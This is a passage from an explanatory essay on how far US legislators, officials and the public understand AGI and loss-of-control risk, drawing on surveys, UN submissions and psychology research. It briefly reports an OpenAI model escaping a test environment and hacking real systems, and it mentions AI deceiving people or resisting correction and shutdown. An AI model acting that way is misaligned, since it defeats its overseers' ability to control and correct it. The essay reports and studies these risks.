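*What Washington Says About AGI*, published in January 2026 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, tried to record the views of every member of Congress. It used one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's statements on AI. It then used another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity and how much they focused on competition with China. About 20 of the 535 members took AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 others.

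Not all members of Congress who took AGI seriously worried about losing control of it. The writer named 21 members and noted that seven were only or mainly concerned with beating China. Three of those most concerned about safety had technical training. Bill Foster is a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu studied computer science, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's course in machine learning in his seventies.

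A later count is twice as high. Segerie reported in mid-2026 that 40 current members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, according to a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He later gave the number as 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats), or about 7 percent of Congress. He counted roughly three members at Level 3.

The counts of 20 members in January and 40 in the summer measured different things, so they don't show that the number doubled in half a year. GPT-4o judged whether a member took AGI seriously, whereas the tracker counted members who had discussed AGI or loss of control at all. The January search also missed people, such as the Republican Dusty Johnson, who is not among the 21 members on its list. At a House committee hearing in June 2025, described in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, Johnson said that anyone who felt no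 urgency about the issue was not paying attention. He suspected that the testimony had badly scared many of his colleagues.

Segerie also writes that the tracker's count has doubled roughly every 5.5 months, from a handful in early 2023. These figures cannot both describe the whole period, because five members doubling at that rate for 40 months would become more than 700, which is more than Congress has. The rate may describe a shorter burst of growth. More members of Congress clearly talk about AGI now, but this rate is not a sound basis for predicting when most of them will.

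In *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* (NOTUS, June 2026), the journalist Anusha Mathur used members' statements and bills to classify them as "critical", "positive" or "mixed". She found enough material to classify 256 members. Nearly 70 percent of Republicans seemed generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of Democrats seemed generally critical.

| Count | Date | Method | Result |
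|---|---|---|---|
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | January 2026 | One AI model searched for statements, another scored them | About 20 members take AGI seriously; no substantial quotes on AI from 151 |
| AI Policy Network tracker, in Segerie | Mid-2026 | Members who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control | 40 |
| NOTUS | June 2026 | A journalist sorted statements and bills, then asked members to check | 256 members with enough material to classify |

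Mathur's work also shows that a public statement can be far from a settled belief. When she emailed every member to ask whether she had classified them correctly, staff of Democrats she had listed as critical sent anxious replies saying that the label was too simple and that their boss also cared about innovation. She ended up with about a dozen fewer Democrats in that group. One of those she moved, Dave Min of California, had warned at a public meeting that the country might face a revolution if Congress did not prepare for AI. His reply to Mathur began with the "tremendous innovation" that AI was bringing. Min may have believed both statements, but a researcher who found only one would have misjudged him.

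Members also have reasons to speak about AI that have little to do with what they know. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* reports that members have introduced hundreds of AI bills, few of which have passed, and that the subject is becoming a source of political power. Silence is just as hard to interpret, since a member may understand the arguments well but see no gain in repeating them. A commenter on the January analysis who works in policy added that some politicians who speak most knowledgeably about a problem vote against every bill to address it.

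All three counts are out of date. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Senator Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes members of both parties proposing policies that month, after several cyber incidents raised fears that developers were losing control of their models. The counts are therefore best read as minimums. They show that at least a few dozen members knew of the issue by the summer, but give little evidence of whether the several hundred who had not mentioned it also knew.

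### What surveys of officials measure

Confidential surveys can reach people who would never make a speech about AI, but most have not asked what those people know about its risks. The exception is a survey of 111 national security practitioners, which the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, ran between 30 April and 15 July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years, mostly in defence, diplomacy or the White House. About one in six of those had worked in or for Congress.

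Their expectations were close to those of the EA leaders who met in February 2026. Sixty-three percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032 and 80 percent by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later. Their median estimate was a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

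The 33 percent isn't directly comparable with the EA leaders' 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment, because an AI system could operate outside human control for an afternoon in one company's network and do little damage. Less than a week after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed a case in which a model had broken out of a test and acted against real systems, so the respondents were not reacting to that news.

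We can infer little about the average official from these people. The institute invited 350 people it found through its own networks and their suggestions, and fewer than a third completed the survey. More than 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey shows that Washington has such insiders in or near government, but not how many officials share their views.

Respondents' descriptions of their colleagues are more useful on that question. In their written answers, almost all agreed that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still", one wrote. Others complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and that the government relied on companies' claims because it could not check them. One respondent, however, said that leaders had focused so much on the risks that it held back innovation.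 Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not question the people described, so this is only testimony from informed witnesses.

Much larger surveys have measured whether policymakers use AI. Penta Group, a consulting firm, surveyed 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff from Congress, the administration and federal agencies. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, and 27 percent said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Daily use was more common among Republicans (69 percent) than Democrats (57 percent), and 13 percent of Democrats avoided AI entirely.

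These people use chatbots much more than the public does, since only 24 percent of American adults told Pew in February that they used them daily. But the British staffer with the chicken recipes had used ChatGPT too. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a farm bill learns a little about chatbots but nothing about what AI companies are trying to build. Frequent users can also be careless. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer, including its time stamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. Luna was unembarrassed and said that most staff use AI.

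CNCT Capitol Pulse polls congressional aides about policy. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* reports that 57 percent of respondents wanted a reasonable combination of federal and state AI rules, and 37 percent wanted only federal rules. Aides to Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers, while President Trump was pressing Congress to override state rules. The result was public by early February 2026, when the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) put the number of congressional aides at 12,000 and their average age at 27.

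HillFaith does not report how many aides answered, and its figures for a related poll are inconsistent. *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 86 percent of aides said the government rather than private industry should regulate AI first, but gives shares of 88 percent for aides over 30 and 94 percent for younger aides. The overall share should fall between those two. HillFaith seems to have averaged the two parties' results without weighting them by the number of aides from each party. Even if the figures were correct, these polls would be weak evidence of what aides know about AI. An aide can prefer a mix of state and federal rules, as Denise can favour licences, without having heard of loss of control.

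### What organisations told the United Nations

Policymakers also learn from what organisations send them. The United Nations received 1,534 written submissions ahead of its Global Dialogue on AI governance, and Segerie and his colleagues searched them for keywords. "Cyber" appeared in 518, about a third. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" in one. By this count, fewer than 1 percent of the submissions mentioned existential risk explicitly.

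Searching for exact strings undercounts some topics more than others. A search for "cyber" also catches "cybersecurity" and "cyberattack", but a search for "artificial general intelligence" misses submissions that use only "AGI". A submission can also describe humans losing control of AI without using the word "takeover". A commenter on Segerie's essay therefore had Claude read every submission and look for loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or similar concerns. It found them in 108 submissions, or 7 percent. One was from the African Union, which warned that AI might deceive people to avoid being shut down, and another was from South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

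Segerie accepted the correction but pointed out that loss of control is not the same as existential risk. With an AI model's help, he rechecked the submissions his tool had tagged as describing AI that pursues its own goals. About ten of them discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. Overall, about one submission in 14 raised loss of control, and fewer than one in 100 raised any of those three outcomes.

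The organisations that left these risks out may still know about them. Segerie describes a joint submission by around ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" that AI must not cross. The groups named no specific risk in the text because they feared that officials who disagreed with one would dismiss the whole letter. His own organisation spent two weeks deciding whether to sign, then declined and sent its own submission. The submissions are therefore better evidence of what diplomats read than of what anyone believes, and a diplomat who read them all would rarely see extinction mentioned.

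### Why legislators have little time to learn

A member of the British House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems, according to García Martínez. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Most of the staff she met knew little about AI. They often said they wanted to learn more but had no time.

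Congress has far more staff, but they have more to do. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (Noveck 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that Americans send Congress more than 81 million messages a year, or about 150,000 for each member. Committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980, and the agencies that supply Congress with research, audits and budget estimates have lost 45 percent of their expertise since the mid-1970s. Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, was arguing that Congress should use AI to handle its mail, and these figures supported her case. She added that a 2024 Supreme Court ruling had shifted responsibility for complex regulation from specialists in federal agencies to congressional offices.

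Congress once had an agency for this kind of problem, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years the office produced about 750 reports on complex technologies, under a board with equal numbers from both parties. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich closed it in the 1990s as part of a drive to shrink the government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that it cost $22 million a year at the end, about $45 million in today's money, though one advocate of reviving it thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. A team at the Government Accountability Office took on part of its work in 2019 and has grown from 49 to more than 100 people. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls that team "better than nothing".

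A revived office would help members who already had questions, because the old one worked on requests from committee leaders. It would do less for a member who never asks because they believe company boards will prevent disasters. Expertise elsewhere in government doesn't necessarily reach legislators either. Britain's AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service rates to attract specialists, yet García Martínez still found most parliamentarians only somewhat familiar with AI.

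Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy, told Transformer that Washington aides increasingly come to him saying their boss wants to do something on AI, with no further direction. Companies are well placed to provide that direction. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google $16.5 million, though only part of that concerned AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, according to Segerie. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

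Lobbying figures do not record what lobbyists said. Several leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about extinction, so meeting with a company does not necessarily leave an official less informed about the danger. But several of the parliamentarians García Martínez met said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. People who might tell policymakers about the risks are also scarce. By one estimate that Segerie cites, American AI governance groups employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

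### Signs of learning

By spring 2026, members of Congress with no record of interest in AI safety were asking about extinction. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held with AI executives and academics on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research.

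Crane had clearly heard the idea, though his question doesn't show whether he knew how many AI scientists share the fear. Most of his colleagues asked about other things. One worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, and another that AI might refuse on moral grounds to let soldiers use lethal force. Eric Burlison of Missouri, who is on the January list of members who take AGI seriously, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked what districts should do to attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the youngest member of Congress, had no faith that Congress would act in time.

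Staff can also take courses, such as the boot camp on AI that Stanford University has run for congressional staff every year since 2022. Participants hear from Stanford scholars, Silicon Valley leaders and civil society groups, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026), and this year's session lasted three days in August. Travel disclosures compiled in LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024) show that 24 staff attended in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, with the parties about equally represented. At most 83 people therefore attended in those three years, fewer than 1 percent of the 12,000 aides in Congress. Other programmes place technologists in members' offices, although critics complain that many of these fellowships have ties to the technology industry.

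## Why do insiders misjudge what other people know?

Most legislators and their staff have had little chance to learn about advanced AI, yet people who work on it sometimes write as if governments had already heard every warning. The best data on what insiders get wrong concern the public. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, as well as about 1,000 AI experts. Of the experts, 79 percent said people in the United States interact with AI "almost constantly" or "several times a day" (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, 2025). Only 27 percent of the adults said they did so that often, and 43 percent said they did so less than several times a week.

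The 79 percent is the share of experts who picked those answers. Pew did not ask them to estimate how many Americans would, so the 52-point gap doesn't measure how wrong they were. The experts may have been right about how much AI people encounter. AI filters people's email and chooses the posts they see, and an expert who counts all of that could reasonably answer "several times a day". But people are not always aware when they are interacting with AI, as Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin. The comparison is better evidence that experts misjudge how much AI people notice, which matters because someone who doesn't think she uses AI has little reason to follow the news about it.

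Experts' habits may have influenced their answers. Ninety-eight percent of them had used a chatbot, compared with a third of the public. Among those who had, 61 percent of experts and 33 percent of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Yam, similarly, saw so many headlines about AI every day that she half expected the public to be tired of the subject. But only 21 percent of Americans told Pew that people make AI out to be a bigger deal than it is, and 36 percent said the opposite.

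### What insiders have written

Some insiders have made the same kind of mistake about governments. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (Heninger, 2024) drew lessons for AI campaigners. A reader replied that AI researchers, investors, governments and bodies like the United Nations were already well aware of the safety problem, and that involving the public would mostly make the debate cruder. The reader had some grounds for this, since governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration the year before, but a government can sign a declaration when only a few of its officials understand the issue. Two years later, hardly any of the submissions to the UN's consultation on AI mentioned extinction.

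Babby (2025) argued in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, a June 2025 EA Forum post, that policymakers already knew AI was "a big deal" and that advocates should move on to what America ought to do about it. Babby cited a congressional hearing and a letter. At the hearing, Representative Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, played a fight scene from *The Matrix* to illustrate misaligned AGI, and Representative Moran, a Republican, warned against letting China automate AI research first. In the letter, 250 policymakers opposed a federal ban on state AI laws, but they could have done so simply to protect the states' powers. Seven months later, the LessWrong analysis found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. Babby may still have been right that policymakers knew AI was a big deal, because a member can think so after hearing only about jobs and China.

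In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie writes that senior colleagues often told him some institution was "already covered", but he then found that almost nobody there had heard about the risks of AI. Sometimes the coverage was a single talk that one person had given in 2023.

These are a few remarks among many thousands, and some insiders, including Segerie, complain that policymakers know too little. The examples show that the mistake happens, but not how common it is. Nobody seems to have asked a sample of EAs or AI safety researchers to estimate what share of the public, or of Congress, has heard of superintelligence.

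### The curse of knowledge

Researchers have studied this kind of mistake in other settings since the 1970s. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what you know when you judge what someone without that knowledge will think. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) asked 51 business students to predict the 1980 earnings of eight companies from analysts' reports. Other students read the same reports with the true 1980 earnings filled in, and tried to guess the first group's average prediction. Their guesses leaned towards the true earnings, even though the first group had never seen them.

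Camerer and colleagues describe the size of this error with a number, *w*:

guess = *w* × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − *w*) × (what the uninformed person believes)

If *w* is 0, the informed person completely ignores their extra knowledge, and if it is 1, they assume that everyone shares it. Suppose the first group predicted earnings of $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00. An informed student with a *w* of 0.4 would guess that the first group predicted $3.40. In the experiment, *w* was usually between 0 and 1. Students made this error even though they were paid for accurate guesses, and telling them the right answer after each guess made no measurable difference. The error was about half as large when students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, partly because the less biased students traded a little more often.

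One of the reports suggests how the error arises. It covered the chemical company Diamond Shamrock, which earned $3.37 a share in 1979, and mentioned that an acquisition had cut that figure by about 30 cents. A student who knows that the company earned $3.66 in 1980 will see this detail as the obvious clue to the increase, and may assume that other readers saw it too. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who reads that a company is spending billions on data centres may take this as a sign of a race to superintelligence, while most readers take it as news about construction.

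Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, found the effect in a different task. Sixty-six students watched clips that alternated between two photographs with one difference, such as a helicopter's missing shadow. Without being told the difference, 20 percent spotted it. Students who had not been told guessed that 30 percent of their uninformed classmates would spot it, while students who had been told guessed 58 percent. People also seem not to notice that knowing the answer makes their guesses worse. Nineteen students gave up a 50-cent bonus to learn the answer before guessing, and none of them guessed accurately enough to earn anything.

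The best-known demonstration is from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. Some participants tapped the rhythm of a famous song on a table, and others tried to name it. Tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but listeners named only 3 of 120. Listeners heard only the taps, without the tune that the tappers had in their heads.

The effect does not apply to every kind of knowledge. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that learning the answer to a trivia question often helps people predict how many others will know it, because a surprising answer reminds them that they did not know it either. An insider may therefore judge fairly well how many people know a surprising fact, such as that Sam Altman signed a warning about extinction. They may be much worse at judging how many people know an argument that seems obvious once explained, such as why a capable AI system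 might resist correction. Nobody has tested this for knowledge about AI.

The curse of knowledge has held up fairly well, since different teams have found it in different tasks, but it can be smaller than early studies suggest. When Rachel Ryskin and Sarah Brown-Schmidt repeated a study of how people reason about someone with a false belief, they found a weaker effect than the original study had. Newton's figures come from a single thesis that never appeared in a journal, so they illustrate the effect better than they measure it.

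Feedback may help people rely less on misleading knowledge. In another experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues, 59 students could copy the guess of someone who had known the answer or someone who had not. Copying the informed guesser cost more and usually earned less. From the third round on, the researchers showed the students the true share of people who had spotted the difference. The proportion who chose informed guessers fell from 32 percent in that round to 19 percent in the sixth. Polls could give insiders similar feedback if they looked at them.

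### Inferential distance

The curse of knowledge affects explanations as well as estimates. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment and of LessWrong, introduced the idea of inferential distance, the number of steps of explanation between what a listener already accepts and the claim being made. He argued that people expect these distances to be short because humans evolved in small bands whose members knew roughly the same things. So when a listener is confused, an expert goes back one step in the explanation instead of the several that are needed.

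Yudkowsky offered an argument rather than an experiment, and his evolutionary story is hard to test, but the practical point does not depend on it. Suppose an AI safety researcher tells Denise, the invented office manager, that developers may not be able to control a superintelligent system. She thinks programmers write a chatbot's replies in advance, so she wonders why they would not simply delete the dangerous ones. The researcher might then explain that such a system could resist correction, which answers a question she does not yet have. The researcher would first need to explain that developers train these systems rather than writing out their behaviour.

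Each extra step also gives the listener another chance to reject the argument. Segerie's case for urgency has five main claims. If a listener had an 80 percent chance of accepting each one, independently of the others, the chance of accepting all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. In practice the chances aren't independent, because someone who accepts the first claim is more likely to accept the next.

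Policymakers rarely have time to follow an argument with many steps. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, roughly estimated that a congressional aide who works 3,000 hours a year has one hour per proposal, assuming six policy areas, 20 topics in each and 25 proposals on each topic. He thought interruptions might reduce that to 20 or 30 minutes. He judged that enough for a regular reader of the EA Forum, who already knows how AI works and why some people fear it, but too little for a typical aide who has never studied neural networks.

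### Assuming that others think as you do

People who hold an opinion or make a choice tend to give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't. This is called the false consensus effect. In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Eat at Joe's". Students who agreed estimated that 62 percent of others would agree, while those who refused estimated that only 33 percent would.

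The false consensus effect has a good replication record. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychology findings, testing each on about half of 125 groups of participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 held up, including false consensus. FORRT's *The "false consensus effect"* lists this successful replication and no failed ones.

It is less clear whether the effect is a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that your own choice is evidence about what others will choose, especially when you know nothing else about them, so it is reasonable to lean a little towards your own answer. On this view, an EA who fears AI should think it somewhat more likely that other people do too. They would be wrong to keep giving their own opinion much weight after seeing a poll of 5,000 people.

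*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports one related test of AI experts. It asked four groups of experts what share of citizens would believe in digital minds (computer systems with experiences of their own) ten years after the first one exists. It also asked them to guess their own group's median answer. AI research and policy experts guessed a median of 53.9 percent, and the true median was 57.5 percent. All four groups guessed too low, by 3.6 to 8.4 points, but chance could explain each gap. The test shows that experts can guess their colleagues' forecasts fairly accurately. It did not ask them to guess what the public believes now, where the curse of knowledge would cause larger errors.

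### Judging the public by one's contacts

Insiders may also misjudge the public because they rarely discuss AI with outsiders. Wiblin, who interviews AI researchers for a living, said that almost everyone he talks to about AI is an insider of some kind, and called this group "completely out of touch" with public feeling.

Suppose Hannah, a researcher at an AI policy institute, discusses work with 50 friends and colleagues, and 45 of them know what "alignment" means in AI. Suppose also that only 20 percent of adults know the term. If she judges the public by her contacts, she will guess 90 percent, which is 70 points too high.

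Hannah knows that her friends are unusual, so she corrects her guess halfway towards the truth, to 55 percent. That is still almost three times the real figure of 20 percent. When she speaks to 200 people at a public library, she expects 110 of them to know the word, but only 40 do. She skips the definition and loses the other 160 within her first minute. Even if she corrected three-quarters of the error, her guess would be 37.5 percent, nearly double the real figure.

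Hannah's contacts are also a poorer sample than their number suggests, because many of them probably learned the term from the same forum, course or book. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) found in *The Illusion of Consensus* that people fail to distinguish agreement among independent sources from agreement that comes from a single source. Hannah might therefore take 45 colleagues who use the word as 45 separate signs that it has spread.

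Hannah would learn more by asking a few strangers than by thinking harder about her friends. If 55 percent of adults knew the term, as she estimates, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that two or fewer of ten randomly chosen adults knew it. Two is the most likely result in her example, so ten short conversations should make her doubt her estimate. The ten people would have to be close to a random sample, which rules out strangers met at a conference.

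### Few insiders meet outsiders at work

The jobs available in the field make such conversations rarer. In 2025 Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people who work on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, which is the 3.6 to 1 ratio that Segerie cites. He counted communications and government relations staff as advocates, split the time of managers and support staff between the two groups, and left out government employees, technical alignment researchers and his own staff of ten.

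Green-Lowe had an interest in this result, because he was trying to raise money for advocacy and his organisation was running out of funds. He also made quick judgements about whom to count and kept the list of names private, so others cannot easily check his figures. But only a large error would change the conclusion. Adding his own staff as ten more advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. Green-Lowe also allowed for researchers' own advocacy by assuming that they spend a tenth of their time on it, at half an advocate's effectiveness, and still got 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

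The count covers only people's jobs, so it doesn't show whom they talk to. Some researchers brief officials often, and an advocate may spend the day with legislators who already agree. Still, most people in the field probably write mainly for colleagues, funders and policy specialists, who seldom need the basics explained. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that, as far as Segerie knows, fewer than five of the main AI safety organisations work with the UN even part of the time. His colleagues had probably heard of the few that did, and so assumed that someone was handling work with the UN.

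Insiders also misjudge what other people know because they are used to discussing AI risk more openly in private than in public. The AI safety movement has historically worked mostly behind the scenes, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and Segerie says that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss extinction freely with him obscure the subject in public. Staff who regularly hear the warning can easily forget that a minister who reads their reports may never have come across it.

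### Underestimating how receptive people are

Insiders can also make the opposite kind of mistake and underestimate how seriously outsiders would take warnings. Gabriel Alfour, who designed ControlAI's campaign of briefings for legislators, argued in February 2026 that most AI policy organisations had made this mistake. He wrote that they acted as if persuasion were the main obstacle, when most legislators and members of the public had never heard of superintelligence or extinction risk from AI.

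Alfour divides the work into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them, and helping them act. He calls persuasion the easiest, because people naturally care about staying alive. But he says experts had told ControlAI that politicians couldn't discuss extinction and binding regulation without seeming extreme. Some advised it to talk about current issues instead. More than 100 British parliamentarians have since backed ControlAI's campaign, which suggests that those experts were too pessimistic about whether politicians would listen.

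One commenter objected that a politician risks little by signing a general statement. Attention and information might be enough to get a signature, the commenter wrote, but passing a law that stops companies from making a great deal of money would require persuading legislators of the whole argument. The objection limits Alfour's claim but doesn't refute it, because he was arguing against people who thought legislators would not even hear the warning.

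An AI safety researcher who had left the field's best-known institute for academia around 2017 had made a similar complaint earlier. He wrote that Uber drivers, academics in other fields and strangers at parties easily understood the basic case, which is that something smarter than us can outsmart us. He thought it strange to speak of a large "inferential gap" between insiders and outsiders, and said that LessWrong readers seemed to resist the idea that outsiders might understand the risk and help. One reply agreed that the basic argument is simple but said that the usual objections, such as that software cannot affect the physical world, take longer to answer. It also said that many people are easily convinced that aliens visit the Earth. People who agree quickly may therefore not still believe the argument a month later.

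The false consensus effect cannot explain this pessimism. It would lead people who fear AI to overestimate how many others share their fear, whereas the insiders Alfour describes underestimated how many would. One guess is that years of ridicule taught them to expect more of it. Another is that people who see their community as unusually clear-sighted doubt that others could reach the same view.

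A simpler explanation is that one error leads to the other. Insiders who overestimate what people know will tend to mistake their silence for rejection. Suppose 5 of 100 legislators speak publicly about losing control of AI. An insider who believes that all 100 have heard the argument will conclude that it convinces 5 percent of those who hear it, and may look for a softer message. But if only 10 have heard it, it has convinced half of them, and the sensible next step is to tell the other 90. The argument would probably convince fewer than half of those 90, since legislators who already care about technology tend to hear such arguments first.

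Alfour blames motives more than mistaken estimates. He thinks the AI safety community rewards clever, indirect plans and avoids offending friends at AI companies, so it keeps finding respectable reasons not to give the warning plainly. He competes for money and influence with the organisations he criticises, and some of them may have chosen quieter work because they thought it more effective. If he is right about their motives, better polling would not change what they say, though Hannah would start defining "alignment" once she saw the figures.

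## Is the gap a lack of information or a real disagreement?

A legislator who never mentions losing control of AI may not have heard of the danger, or may have heard of it and thought it was nonsense. On the information view, people tend to share the concern once they learn what AI developers say about their own products and what those products already do. On the disagreement view, many people have heard the argument and reject it, distrust whoever made it, or care more about the harm AI does now. Briefing more people will close much of the gap between insiders and everyone else if the information view is right, but if the disagreement view is right, most of the people briefed will be better informed and still opposed.

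### The case for missing information

Some people dismiss the danger because they are mistaken about how AI works. In 2023, 31 percent of Americans surveyed by Rethink Priorities disagreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the reasons they gave. About 9 percent of those who disagreed wrote that AI would stay under human control, often because they thought a program can only do what programmers tell it to. One thought that companies must control their systems completely, since they can filter out illegal content. Another 5 percent thought AI could not do harm, usually because it lacks feelings or consciousness. A short explanation might correct these mistakes, but at most a seventh of the people who disagreed made them.

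Some AI experts also lack information. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21 percent of whom had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being shut down. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That fits the view that the gap comes from a lack of information, but researchers who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

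*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports surveys of a Harvard audience before and after an event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes. Eighty-nine people answered both surveys, and their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the argument, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

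The information view predicts this pattern, but the audience was unusual. Its median estimate was about 50 percent before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. There was also no control group, and people answered the second survey just after listening to him.

Real events may inform people better than arguments do. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the consultancy Engagious tested messages on groups of conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of it,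 many were horrified, and warnings of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering. Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too. Still, these participants seem to have lacked information about events rather than arguments.

### The case for real disagreement

Most of the reasons people gave Rethink Priorities do not seem to come from a lack of information. The most common, given by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter more, especially climate change. Another 23 percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22 percent said it was not a threat yet. That last answer is partly a forecast, because it assumes there will be time to act later. One person doubted the danger because Siri could not reliably take dictation, and better products may have changed their mind since.

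Other critics know the claims about AI well and reject them. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes left-wing American writers who see chatbots as machines that guess the next word and consider it settled what AI will be able to do. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told 80,000 Hours that progressive critics could not accept that AGI was coming, because that would mean believing big technology companies were about to do something meaningful. This distrust comes from experience with the companies, and another briefing is unlikely to remove it. But some of the critics' claims are about facts. *The Nation* compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's and concluded that AI could not learn and develop as a human would. Models have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

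Other critics dispute priorities. *The AGI Mythology*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI makes AI's advance seem inevitable and gives governments an excuse to ignore what current systems do to people. *Nature* made a related argument in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. Someone can accept that principle and still think a government with limited time should deal first with harms it can see.

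The best evidence of real disagreement comes from people who still disagreed after weeks of studying and debating the question. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, debated and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

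The sceptics and the concerned group both expected powerful AI to arrive, and put the chance that it would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100 at about 90 percent. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

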